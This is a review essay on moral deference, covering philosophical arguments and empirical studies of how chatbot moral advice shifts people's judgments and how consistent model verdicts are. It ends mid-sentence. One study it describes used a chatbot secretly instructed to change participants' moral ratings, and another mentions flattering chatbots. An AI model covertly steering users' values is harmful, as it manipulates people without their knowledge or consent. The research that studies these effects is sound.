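But the brother needs a view before the end of the month. If he ignores the priest's opinion, he has to rely on his own impressions, which may be worse. Hopkins's rule concerns belief, so perhaps the brother could act on the advice without believing it, as Howell's man wears the shirt his wife picks out. This would be a strange compromise, because he would be helping to decide where his father lives based on a view he has no right to hold.

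Sliwa's everyday examples challenge the rule more strongly. An engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the groom's richer parents to pay more towards the wedding. A journalist going to a war zone doesn't know whether keeping it from her family would amount to lying to them. A schoolgirl can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. Each asks a friend whose judgement they trust and accepts the answer, and none of them seems to do anything wrong.

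Sliwa gives two reasons why they are right to ask. The first is that they may be biased. The couple will have to cover any shortfall themselves, so they have an interest in concluding that the request is fair. Thinking harder may not help, since the same interest can distort their second thoughts, or they may overcorrect. The daughter may be biased too, because she is exhausted and a care home would make her life easier. If she suspects that this is affecting her judgement, she has a good reason to trust her friend's view over her own. The second reason is that some people are better at noticing particular wrongs. Hills cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it unless it is blatant. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even when he couldn't see why.

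Hopkins could allow exceptions for people who are biased or poor at noticing what matters. But almost everyone is biased about their own family, and family problems are among the most common reasons people seek moral advice, so the exceptions would permit much of what the rule was meant to forbid.

Hills offers a different defence, which separates advice from testimony. She says that people who take advice examine it critically, whereas people who trust testimony simply believe it. Sliwa replies that people can think more or less critically about either. A patient should question even a trusted doctor who recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache. And someone who asks for moral advice because she distrusts her own reasoning may be right to accept it with very little thought.

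Sliwa also explains why some examples of moral deference look bad. In one, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether to ruin his expensive suit to save her. It seems disturbing that Sam doesn't already know the answer, but given that he doesn't, he is right to phone. Thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, so one friend's opinion isn't reliable enough to settle the matter. The same is true of one art expert's opinion about a painting that other experts consider a fake. Some people ask for advice with bad motives, like a woman who consults her mother about every hard decision so that she can blame her mother if it goes wrong.

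These explanations cover most of the troubling cases, but the one about disagreement doesn't apply to Google Morals, since Howell stipulates that the app is reliable. The dispute over that case depends on whether readers still feel uneasy about someone who looks up a hard question for honest reasons. Howell does, but Sliwa's examples suggest that the feeling may fade when the question is ordinary.

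### Howell: a belief cut off from character

Howell agrees with Hills that people who defer usually lack understanding, but he doesn't think this is the whole problem. He describes Urkel, a trained ethicist with no moral feelings or intuitions. Urkel asks Google whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, learns that it is, and can then explain and apply the idea as well as anyone. Urkel would pass Hills's tests of understanding, yet he still seems to lack something important. Howell also describes Ursula, who can't follow or give sophisticated moral explanations but reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. He finds her admirable.

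On Howell's account, Ursula has a character whose parts work together. A generous person believes that she should give, wants to give and feels glad when she does, and each of these strengthens the others. A belief taken from an adviser comes without the desire and the feeling. Howell compares it to hearing from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera, which a person may believe without wanting to hear it. Likewise, someone could learn from Google Morals that strangers' needs matter as much as his own and remain unmoved by them.

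Howell concludes that deference can reveal an existing defect, since a person with the right feelings would often have known the answer already. Howell also argues that it can hold back the growth of good character, because a belief that rests only on an adviser's word doesn't connect with the person's other values or help them with new cases.

The first conclusion fits only some versions of the brother. If he heard his father beg to stay in his own house and formed no opinion until the priest spoke, he may not care enough about what his father wants. But he may have cared deeply about both his father's wishes and his father's safety, and been unable to decide between them. In that case his uncertainty reflects well on him, and he is asking the priest only to weigh values he already holds, which troubles Howell less.

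The second conclusion is a prediction. The brother might agree that his father should stay at home but feel no urge to help with the shopping or drive over when he doesn't answer the phone. Hills replies that this can also happen to people who make up their own minds. A woman may see for herself that helping the needy is right and not care very much. A true belief from a trusted adviser could also be the first step towards a better character, with the feelings and reasons coming later. Howell could answer that the belief would then no longer rest on deference. Neither offers evidence about what happens to people who defer a great deal, so the prediction remains untested.

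### Enoch: the risk to other people

The arguments so far have mostly concerned what a person could lose by deferring, but Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, considers the harm to others if that person refuses to defer. Knutzen recounts Enoch's example from his own life in Israel. When fighting breaks out, Enoch tends to share the national mood and regrets it only weeks later, while his colleague Alon takes a more sober view from the start. Enoch concludes that when the next conflict starts, he should adopt Alon's opinion, especially if he has to vote.

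The principle behind this is that people must minimise the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal. Suppose the brother judges family questions like this one correctly seven times out of ten, and the priest nine times out of ten. The brother then has a 30% chance of supporting a decision that wrongs his father if he relies on himself, and a 10% chance if he follows the priest. By insisting on his own judgement, he triples a risk that falls mainly on his father. He would find it hard to justify this to his father by saying that he wanted to exercise his moral understanding.

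The condition that other things are equal is important. Suppose each of the priest's mistakes does five times as much harm as one of the brother's, perhaps because the priest underestimates physical danger. If one of the brother's mistakes counts as 1 unit of harm, his expected harm is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, while the priest's is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The brother should then rely on himself, although he is wrong more often. In real life he wouldn't have these figures and would have to judge the priest's reliability from a few past cases.

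Enoch still thinks moral deference is odd. *Moral Deference*, which summarizes his argument, traces this to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgements. These respond to the particular thing that is good or bad, such as an old man's distress at leaving his house, and not to the bare fact that something is wrong. A person who defers may sincerely care about avoiding wrongdoing without responding to the man's distress. Enoch thinks this is a reason for our unease, but not a reason to refuse good advice.

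### A presumption against lasting deference

Knutzen accepts that deference is sometimes required but thinks Enoch's argument would require it too often. Unless something counts against deferring, people would have to defer whenever they reasonably believed someone else was more likely to be right. Parents don't have to hand their child over to a neighbour who would raise the child slightly better, and Knutzen argues that people may likewise accept some risk of moral error in order to live as moral agents.

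He therefore proposes a presumption in favour of thinking for oneself, which strong enough reasons can override. He doesn't base it on understanding, because understanding is hard to achieve, and people with less education or ability would then have less reason to think for themselves. He appeals instead to four features of moral life:

- **Justifying oneself to others.** If the father asks his son why he should stay at home, "the priest says so" tells him about the priest and nothing about his own situation.
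- **Correcting mistakes.** A community is more likely to notice that its moral rules are wrong if many people think about them separately. When people copy each other, errors spread. A single app that everyone consulted would make this problem worse.
- **Taking part fully.** Moral rules apply to everyone, and people face serious blame for breaking them. Knutzen imagines an institution that ostracises anyone who doesn't hop on one foot at bus stops, without anybody knowing why. People should be able to see more point than this in the rules they live by.
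- **Reasoning well.** People who collect verdicts without explanations will find it harder to judge new cases. Knutzen cites psychological research in which people who looked for explanations were more likely to discover general patterns.

An occasional act of deference does little damage to any of these, but a lifelong habit could damage all of them. Knutzen would therefore advise the brother to follow the priest now if he has good reason to think the priest judges better, because the decision is serious and the care home needs an answer this month. Afterwards, the brother should try to work out why the priest was right, if he can and has no more important use for his time. The weak point of this view is that Knutzen doesn't say exactly how much risk to others is acceptable. He says only that deference is clearly required when a person has to act, the stakes are substantial and someone else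 is better placed to judge. That leaves many less urgent cases to individual judgement.

### Is following good moral advice ever impermissible?

Suppose the priest is right, the brother has good grounds for trusting him, and the brother tells his sister that their father should stay at home. Howell's objection concerns the brother, not his action. Howell says that many people should defer often, and he compares deferring to using a flathead screwdriver because no Phillips is available. A Phillips would have been better, but there was nothing wrong with using the flathead.

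Hills argues that the brother's action has less moral worth, but she still counts it as right. In an earlier paper, which Sliwa quotes, she wrote more severely that it is unacceptable for mature adults to refuse to think about moral questions themselves. But the fault she describes there is refusing to think, and Sreenivasan has shown that people can accept advice without doing that. Knutzen's presumption does count against deferring itself, but not enough to forbid it when a decision is urgent and important.

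Only Hopkins's rule would forbid the brother to believe the priest. The rule governs belief, not action, so it would need a further step to condemn what he does about his father. It also implies that the journalist, the schoolgirl and Peter have no right to beliefs they seem right to accept, which is a strong reason to reject it as a general rule. If Enoch is correct, the brother might act wrongly by refusing the advice, because his father would bear the extra risk. He can still be criticised for never asking his sister why she agreed with the priest.

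## Does advice from AI change people's moral judgments?

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, cite an estimate that 900 million people use ChatGPT every week. If one in a hundred of them asked it a moral question each week, it would answer nine million. How much this matters depends on what people ask for and on whether the answers change their minds.

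### What people ask for

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, searched real conversations for personal questions that have no single correct answer, such as whether to quit a job or leave a partner. In their terms, people use a chatbot as an oracle when they ask it to supply the judgement itself. The alternative is to ask for help in reaching their own. Cheng and colleagues distinguish four tasks and give each an oracle role and a non-oracle role. The daughter with the eighty-four-year-old father might write any of the following:

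| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why is my brother avoiding me?" | Contextualizer: "What are some reasons he might be avoiding me?" |
| Judging whether something is acceptable | Evaluator: "Am I selfish for wanting Dad in a home?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see this?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I accept the room?" | Strategist: "What are my options this month?" |
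| Writing something | Ghost-writer: "Write an email turning down the room." | Editor: "Here is my email. Make it warmer." |

A language model sorted the messages into these roles. As a check, two people independently sorted 219 of them and agreed with the model about as well as with each other. The researchers did not count messages that only describe a feeling or a situation, because the words alone don't show whether the user wants a verdict.

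They first analysed about 68,000 prompts from two public collections. Around 60,000 came from WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024, which the researchers had already filtered for prompts with some personal element. The rest came from ThoughtTrace, which covers 1,058 people in 2026. The eight roles accounted for 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts. Users asked for a verdict more than 90% of the time when they wanted to understand someone or know whether something was acceptable, but handed the task over only about half the time when they were choosing what to do or writing something. In ThoughtTrace, men and people under 34 made more oracle requests than women and older people.

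To follow the same people over several years, Cheng and colleagues asked 52 Americans to upload their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose steadily (r = 0.80), with more requests for decisions and interpretations and fewer for lists of options. The correlation measures how steady the rise was, not how large. The share of requests for interpretations and verdicts also rose in WildChat, but that collection ends in May 2024, so the evidence for a rise up to 2026 comes from these 52 people. The researchers chose them because they regularly used chatbots for personal matters, which may exaggerate the trend, since some of them will have picked up the habit only recently.

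These figures also cover much more than moral advice. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to set their fitness goals counts as using it as a decision-maker. The evaluator role comes closest to moral advice, but it also includes predictions.

Most donors misjudged how they used chatbots. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked their uses of chatbots, and only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most frequent one. As a group, they ranked asking for decisions fourth, although it was the most common use. They ranked asking for different perspectives second, although it was second to last. After seeing the results, 25 said they used AI about the right amount, and 23 said they used it more than they would like. One donor "kind of felt a little gross" about having asked AI what to do so often.

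People also seem to ask a machine for verdicts more readily than they ask a person. Cheng and colleagues had 520 Americans discuss a decision they were facing, either with a chatbot or with someone they believed to be another participant. Requests for a verdict ("oracle requests") made up 20.0% of the messages to the chatbot and 11.1% of those to the supposed person. But the supposed person was a language model playing a human, so some of the difference may come from the way it replied. In a separate three-week study, people made slightly more oracle requests to chatbots that consistently flattered or contradicted them than to a balanced one.

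### The stranger on the bridge

*The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) first showed that people's moral judgements shift towards what ChatGPT recommends. The experiment took place in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, and used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the stranger.

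The researchers asked ChatGPT several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each participant one version of the dilemma and one of these answers. Some participants learned that the answer came from a chatbot, while others read that it came from a "moral advisor". The advice affected judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view.

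Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements they said they would have made without it still varied with the advice they had read, in much the same way as their actual judgements. This should not happen if the advice had no effect on them. Only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgement without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

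The experiment had no group without advice, so it cannot show how far each answer moved people from their starting point. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed data from only the 767 who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who skimmed the advice may have been less affected by it.

ChatGPT's answers included arguments, which might have persuaded people. To test this, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, showed half of the participants only the recommendation, without the arguments. They ran the experiment in May 2023, using only the bridge version, and analysed the answers of 1,269 people. The paper appeared in a journal in 2026 as *Justification optional*. The table gives the percentage of each group who approved of pushing the stranger, alongside the results of the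 earlier experiment.

| Experiment | Named adviser | Argument included | Approval after advice to push | Approval after advice not to push | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Moral adviser | Yes | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| December 2022 | ChatGPT | Yes | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| May 2023 | Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| May 2023 | Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
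| May 2023 | ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |

Including an argument made no significant difference with either adviser. If anything, the gaps were slightly larger without one. Krügel and colleagues also found no significant difference between ChatGPT and the moral adviser. But when the advice included an argument, the gap was smaller for ChatGPT in both experiments, and in the first, the difference between advisers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). People may therefore discount a chatbot's moral advice a little.

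Participants rated advice as more plausible when it came with an argument, but they were no more likely to follow it. Those who followed ChatGPT's advice rated their adviser's moral authority lower than those who followed the moral adviser did (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6, for advice with an argument). But they found the advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79), although the recommendation and the argument were the same. Krügel and colleagues think that people followed the advice first and justified it to themselves afterwards, and that those who followed ChatGPT couldn't point to its authority, so they told themselves that its advice made sense.

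These ratings come only from people who followed the advice, so there is another possible explanation for them. People who don't respect a source may follow its advice only when they find it convincing. If so, the people who followed ChatGPT's advice would rate it highly without having invented a justification.

### Laptops and used cars

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested advice on ordinary conflicts between a person's own interests and someone else's, rather than on dilemmas hardly anyone will face, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one of the study's dilemmas, a person agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. In another, someone agrees to go to a birthday party and then gets the chance to see their favourite band instead.

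In the first study, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. Some participants always received advice to choose the selfish option, and others to choose the generous one. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy, wrote it. Participants then used a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous) to mark what should be done.

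People who had read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end of the scale than people who had read generous advice. It made no significant difference whether they thought a philosopher or a chatbot had written the advice, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100). They rated the quality of the selfish advice much lower than that of the generous advice (39.2 against 78.9). Because no group judged without advice, the study can't show whether the selfish advice made people more selfish, the generous advice made them more generous, or both.

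The second study, with 490 participants, solved this problem by asking for their view both before and after the advice. In between, they tried out AdviceAI, which was presented as an experimental chatbot. It was actually GPT-4o, instructed to give either useful advice or advice that only looked useful. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plants. At the end, AdviceAI appeared to give advice on the original dilemma, but the text every participant read was one of the sensible ones from the first study.

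Participants rated the quality of the useful version of AdviceAI at 38.0 and the useless version at −33.4, on a scale from −50 to 50. But AdviceAI's quality had no detectable effect on how far its final advice moved them. In the researchers' statistical model, selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option whether AdviceAI had been useful or useless. Generous advice moved them about 6 points the other way after the useful version and about 11 points after the useless one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

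This null result limits how much an adviser's record could have mattered here, though the record may still have had some effect. With the useful version, selfish and generous advice pushed people's answers about 24 points apart. A 95% confidence interval, calculated from the paper's standard error, suggests that a bad record reduced this effect by no more than about 5 points. Participants may also have decided that AdviceAI had improved. After they read its sensible final advice, their average rating of the useless version rose from −33.4 to about zero.

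In the third study, with 663 participants, AdviceAI gave useful answers during the trial and then always recommended the selfish option. The researchers varied the reasons it gave. One group read the original arguments. Another read a recommendation with no argument, followed by a neutral description of the dilemma to match the length. The last group read absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sold for only $200.

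The recommendation with no argument moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Good reasons moved them about 10 points, judging by the paper's averages, but the difference was not statistically significant. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, towards the generous option. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this and say it should be interpreted cautiously.

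The effect of the reasonable advice was modest. Across the two groups that didn't see absurd reasons, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9. If we treat the advice as a recommendation of −50, participants moved 8.4 of a possible 75.3 points, which gives a weight of advice of about 0.11. For factual estimates, the weight is usually about 0.3. The comparison is rough because AdviceAI never named a point on the scale.

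The third study doesn't rule out that reasons matter. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in the final answers, which is 8 or 9 points on this scale, so they could easily have missed a real difference of 3 points. The advice with no argument also contained a reason. It told participants to sell the laptop "for more money" and reminded them that they could get $300 online, which is the main reason for breaking the promise to the uncle.

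AdviceAI recommended only selfish options in this study, and most people can see for themselves why an extra $100 is attractive. They might need more convincing to accept advice to make a sacrifice. All three studies also used participants in the UK and advice from a single version of GPT-4o. People in other countries or people who talk to newer models might respond differently.

### Low trust doesn't protect people from influence

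Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, measured trust directly in four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find a group in hiding. Each then read advice from a human or AI adviser. The advice was either utilitarian, which here meant accepting one death for better consequences overall, or based on the rule that killing is wrong.

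Participants trusted the AI adviser less than the human one, even when both gave the same advice. They were less willing to rely on it for other issues and would put more blame on a person who followed it. Those who agreed with an AI adviser were also less likely to expect to agree with it again than those who agreed with a human. Participants trusted both human and AI advisers less if their advice was utilitarian, particularly when the victim's death was the means of saving the others.

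Myers and Everett did not ask participants to judge the dilemmas again after the advice, so their study can't show whether distrust kept the advice from influencing them. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) measured both trust and influence among 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, especially when the advice was utilitarian, but they still tended to adjust their own judgements towards AI advice, especially when it appealed to moral rules. The mismatch between trust and influence is therefore not limited to the UK.

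Surveys of whether people trust AI with moral questions are therefore a poor measure of how much it influences them. Labelling advice as AI-generated may do little to reduce its influence. In the 2022 experiment, participants who knew they were reading ChatGPT's answer still followed it, which led Krügel and colleagues to doubt that transparency is enough. Distrust could have its main effect by stopping people from asking AI for advice, but these experiments cannot test that because every participant received advice without asking for it.

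The experiments also compared the names attached to the advice, not actual human and AI advisers. In the trolley and laptop studies, a chatbot wrote the advice attributed to the "moral advisor" and to Frederick Shields. The results suggest that the same text has about the same influence under either name. They don't show that a chatbot would influence the daughter as much as her priest, who knows her father and can ask what he said last week.

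### How long the changes last

A shift of a few points matters more if it lasts. To look for lasting effects, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from overall consequences. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas about harmful acts with one of the chatbots.

In ten of the dilemmas, the harmful act leads to a better result overall, so the two ways of reasoning conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small, and both ways of reasoning reject the act. This makes it possible to give each person two separate scores, using the standard formulas:

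utilitarian score: U = A − C

rule-based score: D = C / (1 − U)

Here A is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the two ways of reasoning agree, and C is the share they reject when the two conflict. Someone who rejects 8 of 10 acts in the first kind of dilemma and 5 of 10 in the second has a utilitarian score of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and a rule-based score of 0.5/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. A person who answers every dilemma as a utilitarian would has U = 1, which makes the second formula divide by zero, so the researchers had to leave out the few participants who answered this way.

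In their first study, 124 people judged the dilemmas three times: alone, a week later while talking to one of the chatbots, and alone again two weeks after that. The conversations were short, about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. People who talked to the rule-based chatbot came away with higher rule-based scores, and those who talked to the utilitarian one with higher utilitarian scores. The two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule-based score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score.

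Two weeks later, these differences had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73. The difference in rule-based scores had shrunk by about 40%, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered and repeated their earlier answers, although Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this.

Their second study tested whether the chatbots' influence spread to subjects they had not discussed. After judging the dilemmas, 274 Americans gave their opinions on 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the death penalty. A control group judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule-based scores, and the analysis linked this rise to a lower willingness to vote for all 11 policies. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores but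 had no consistent effect on policy views.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that rule-based thinking makes people wary of actively supporting anything that might be wrong, so they prefer to leave existing policies alone. This would explain why they turned against policies from both the left and the right. The result is less certain than the change in scores, because the analysis assumes that nothing else connects people's rule-based scores with their policy opinions.

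Teng and colleagues also found changes that lasted two weeks, but their study was very small, with 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, 47 of whom answered the follow-up. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After rating four of the acts, they discussed each one for five minutes with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their minds. After rating the other four, they chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

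The chatbot argued that an act was less serious if the participant had given it a high rating, and worse if the rating was low. Ratings that it tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings that it tried to raise rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67, but these figures come from only 26 people. Ratings of acts that participants had not discussed hardly changed.

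With so few participants, one or two unusual people can change an average. The researchers removed two outliers from their main comparison, and the result at the follow-up was still only just significant (p = 0.043). The design also makes it hard to tell persuasion from ordinary variation. Someone who rates an act 8 today may well rate it 7 next time without talking to anybody, because extreme answers tend to be followed by more moderate ones. Since the chatbot always pushed away from the side of the scale the participant first chose, this drift would look like successful persuasion.

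The stable ratings in the neutral condition don't remove this worry, because their average was near the middle of the scale, where high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up could have canceled out. Teng and colleagues say additional analyses ruled out this explanation. A larger study that randomly assigned the direction of persuasion would be more convincing.

The researchers also conclude that participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence, because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it just as much. Most everyday AI advice comes from chatbots that have no secret instructions to change the user's mind, so ordinary use could have smaller effects.

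### Why people follow the advice

People who weigh an adviser's reasons should respond more to advice with good reasons than to advice with none, and people who rely on an adviser's reputation should respond more to an adviser they trust. The trolley and laptop experiments found little sign of either pattern, and the papers reporting them explain participants' responses differently.

Landes and colleagues call this deference because people moved towards an option the chatbot recommended, whether or not it gave good reasons. This is weaker than the brother's deference to the priest, since participants kept most of their original view. It is also odder, because the brother thinks the priest is wise, while participants followed AdviceAI even after it had recommended interpretive dance. Most also denied that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change their answer.

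Krügel and colleagues argue that advice influences people because moral dilemmas are difficult and unpleasant, and any recommendation offers a way out, whoever makes it. They are more tentative in the published version, where they write that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape". Some people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues described something similar. One felt overwhelmed by decisions and wanted something else to take care of them, and another let AI decide mainly when under stress.

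These comments explain why someone might ask for advice, but not why people accept it. Krügel and colleagues did not measure distress or compare hard dilemmas with easy ones. Advice also changed people's answers when they chose between $200 and $300 for a laptop, which is hardly an agonising decision. If people accepted any advice that let them escape a dilemma, the absurd advice should have persuaded some of them, but it moved their answers in the opposite direction.

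To explain that result, Landes and colleagues propose that people check only whether advice seems good enough. They look for obvious signs of a problem and, if they find none, lean towards the recommendation. People often check a chatbot's code or routine emails the same way. The proposal fits the results of all three studies, including the case of a useless adviser whose last answer looked sensible. But the researchers formed it after seeing those results, and a mistake like the warning about sentient laptops is about as easy to spot as any.

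A better test would use arguments that sound reasonable but contain a serious flaw. Suppose the chatbot tells the daughter that her father's doctor thinks he would be safer in a home, so his own wishes no longer settle the matter. The argument is fluent and not absurd, but it leaves out that her father understands the risk and is entitled to take it. If people check only for obvious faults, this argument should persuade them almost as much as a sound one.

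These accounts are compatible. The daughter might want relief from a hard decision, glance at the chatbot's answer for anything strange, and then defer to it. But the accounts may not explain what happens in longer conversations. The rule-based chatbot in the study by Lyu and colleagues never told anyone what to think about vaccination or the death penalty, so participants could not have been deferring to its verdict on them. They may have picked up a way of reasoning and applied it themselves, or become more cautious about anything controversial. To find out which happened, researchers would have to ask participants to explain their answers on new cases, which is how Hills would test for moral understanding.

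## How good and how consistent is the moral advice that AI gives?

If a chatbot can shift people's moral judgments, the quality of its advice matters. Researchers have no universally accepted list of correct answers to check the advice against, so they have measured three other things: how people rate the advice, whether it stays the same when nothing morally relevant changes, and whether it tells people when they are wrong. An adviser can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a chatbot that told all its users they were right might get excellent ratings but would never correct anyone. Consistent advice can also be poor, as it would be if a chatbot told everyone with an elderly parent to choose the care home, whatever their circumstances.

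### How people rate the advice

Two research teams have compared chatbots with The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the *New York Times Magazine*. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

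The other comparison began in 2023 at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026), Christian Terwiesch and two colleagues showed people advice from Appiah and from ChatGPT without saying which was which. Participants preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time, and even experienced professionals couldn't tell which was more useful. The team also tested whether 642 people would accept such advice. Before seeing any, 72.6% preferred a human adviser. This fell to 53.2% after people saw the quality of the AI's advice, and to 46.3% when the researchers hid the source.

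These ratings show that readers found the advice clear and sensible, which rules out some kinds of bad advice. They are much weaker evidence that it was morally right. Readers judge whether advice is "correct" mostly by their own moral views, so a high average may only mean that the advice is close to what most of them already think. In a slaveholding society, for example, readers might have rated advice to free their slaves lower than advice that accepted slavery. Terwiesch told Penn Today that Appiah's own explanation was that the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average".

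Ratings also depend on things other than moral quality. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay about his research group's tests of language models, Lazar warns that a response's length and style often sway human raters. The advice's conclusion also affects ratings. When Landes and colleagues had GPT-4o write both selfish and generous advice, participants rated the selfish advice far lower. People who rate a column usually don't have the problem it discusses, so they don't see what happens to someone who follows the advice.

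### Rewriting the same dilemma

An adviser who changes their verdict because of the weather can't be reliable, whichever verdict is right. Consistency is therefore easier to test than correctness. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested it with posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", as follows:

1. They collected 2,939 posts from January to March 2025. They chose recent posts so that fewer of them would appear in the models' training data.
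2. They had one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite each post in 11 ways while keeping the conflict the same. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that the conflict was the same in all of them.
3. They asked four other models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, to judge every version. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or decline to give a verdict, and then explain its answer.
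4. They ran each original post three times and took the most common verdict as the starting point.
5. They counted how often the verdict on a rewritten post differed from that starting point.

They also kept the text the same and changed how they asked for the verdict. The table gives the combined results for all four models. The last three rows come from only 100 original posts.

| What changed | Example | Verdicts that changed |
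|---|---|---|
| Surface details | Adding a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cues | Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Telling the story about "the main person" instead of "I" | 24.3% |
| Order of the answer | Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Place of the instructions | Moving them to the system message, where developers set up a chatbot | 22.5% |
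| No instructions | Sending only the post and letting the model reply freely | 55.0% |

Models sometimes change their verdicts even when the post stays the same, because their answers involve some chance. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 96.1% of the original posts, and DeepSeek V3 for 86.6%. On average, the models' three runs disagreed on 8.3% of posts, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% of verdicts that changed after surface edits as mostly noise. This is too generous to the models, because three runs have more opportunities to disagree than a single comparison does, so chance alone should change fewer than 8.3% of verdicts in a single comparison. For GPT-4.1, surface edits changed 7.3% of verdicts, although its three runs disagreed on only 3.9% of posts.

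Of the verdict changes caused by rewriting the post, 58.0% moved the narrator from blamed to cleared or the other way round. The proportion was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen2.5. Verdicts that blamed only the other person were the most stable, and those that blamed nobody or everybody were the least stable. The size of that difference is unclear because the paper gives both 30.2% and 54.0% as the rate of change for verdicts that nobody was at fault.

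Some of the persuasive cues could reasonably change a verdict. One post came from a man who questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink Earl Grey, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said at first that nobody was at fault. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three models blamed him. A human reader might also think worse of a man so sure of himself. Across all the posts, this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, so the models weren't simply agreeing with whatever the narrator claimed.

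A change of verdict is harder to defend when only the point of view or the order of the answer has changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how the question is asked matters more than anything else they tested. But they chose the posts for that part of the study so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts were that only the other person was to blame, and those verdicts are the stable ones. So the last three rates in the table would probably be lower for a typical set of posts, and we can't compare them directly with the first three.

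Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering also gave inconsistent verdicts. The researchers tested o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking, and 19.4% of the models' verdicts changed depending on how the question was asked. The study did not test people, so it can't show whether a human adviser, such as a priest, would be more consistent when told the same story twice in different words.

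### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers to the trolley problem than GPT-4o did. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and varied the wording. The original prompt contained the words "You know the Trolley Problem" and the question "Should I pull the lever?", but no description of the dilemma. In another version, the question was whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. Himmelreich put each version to each model 100 times, and did the same for pushing the stranger off the bridge. The table shows how often the models answered yes.

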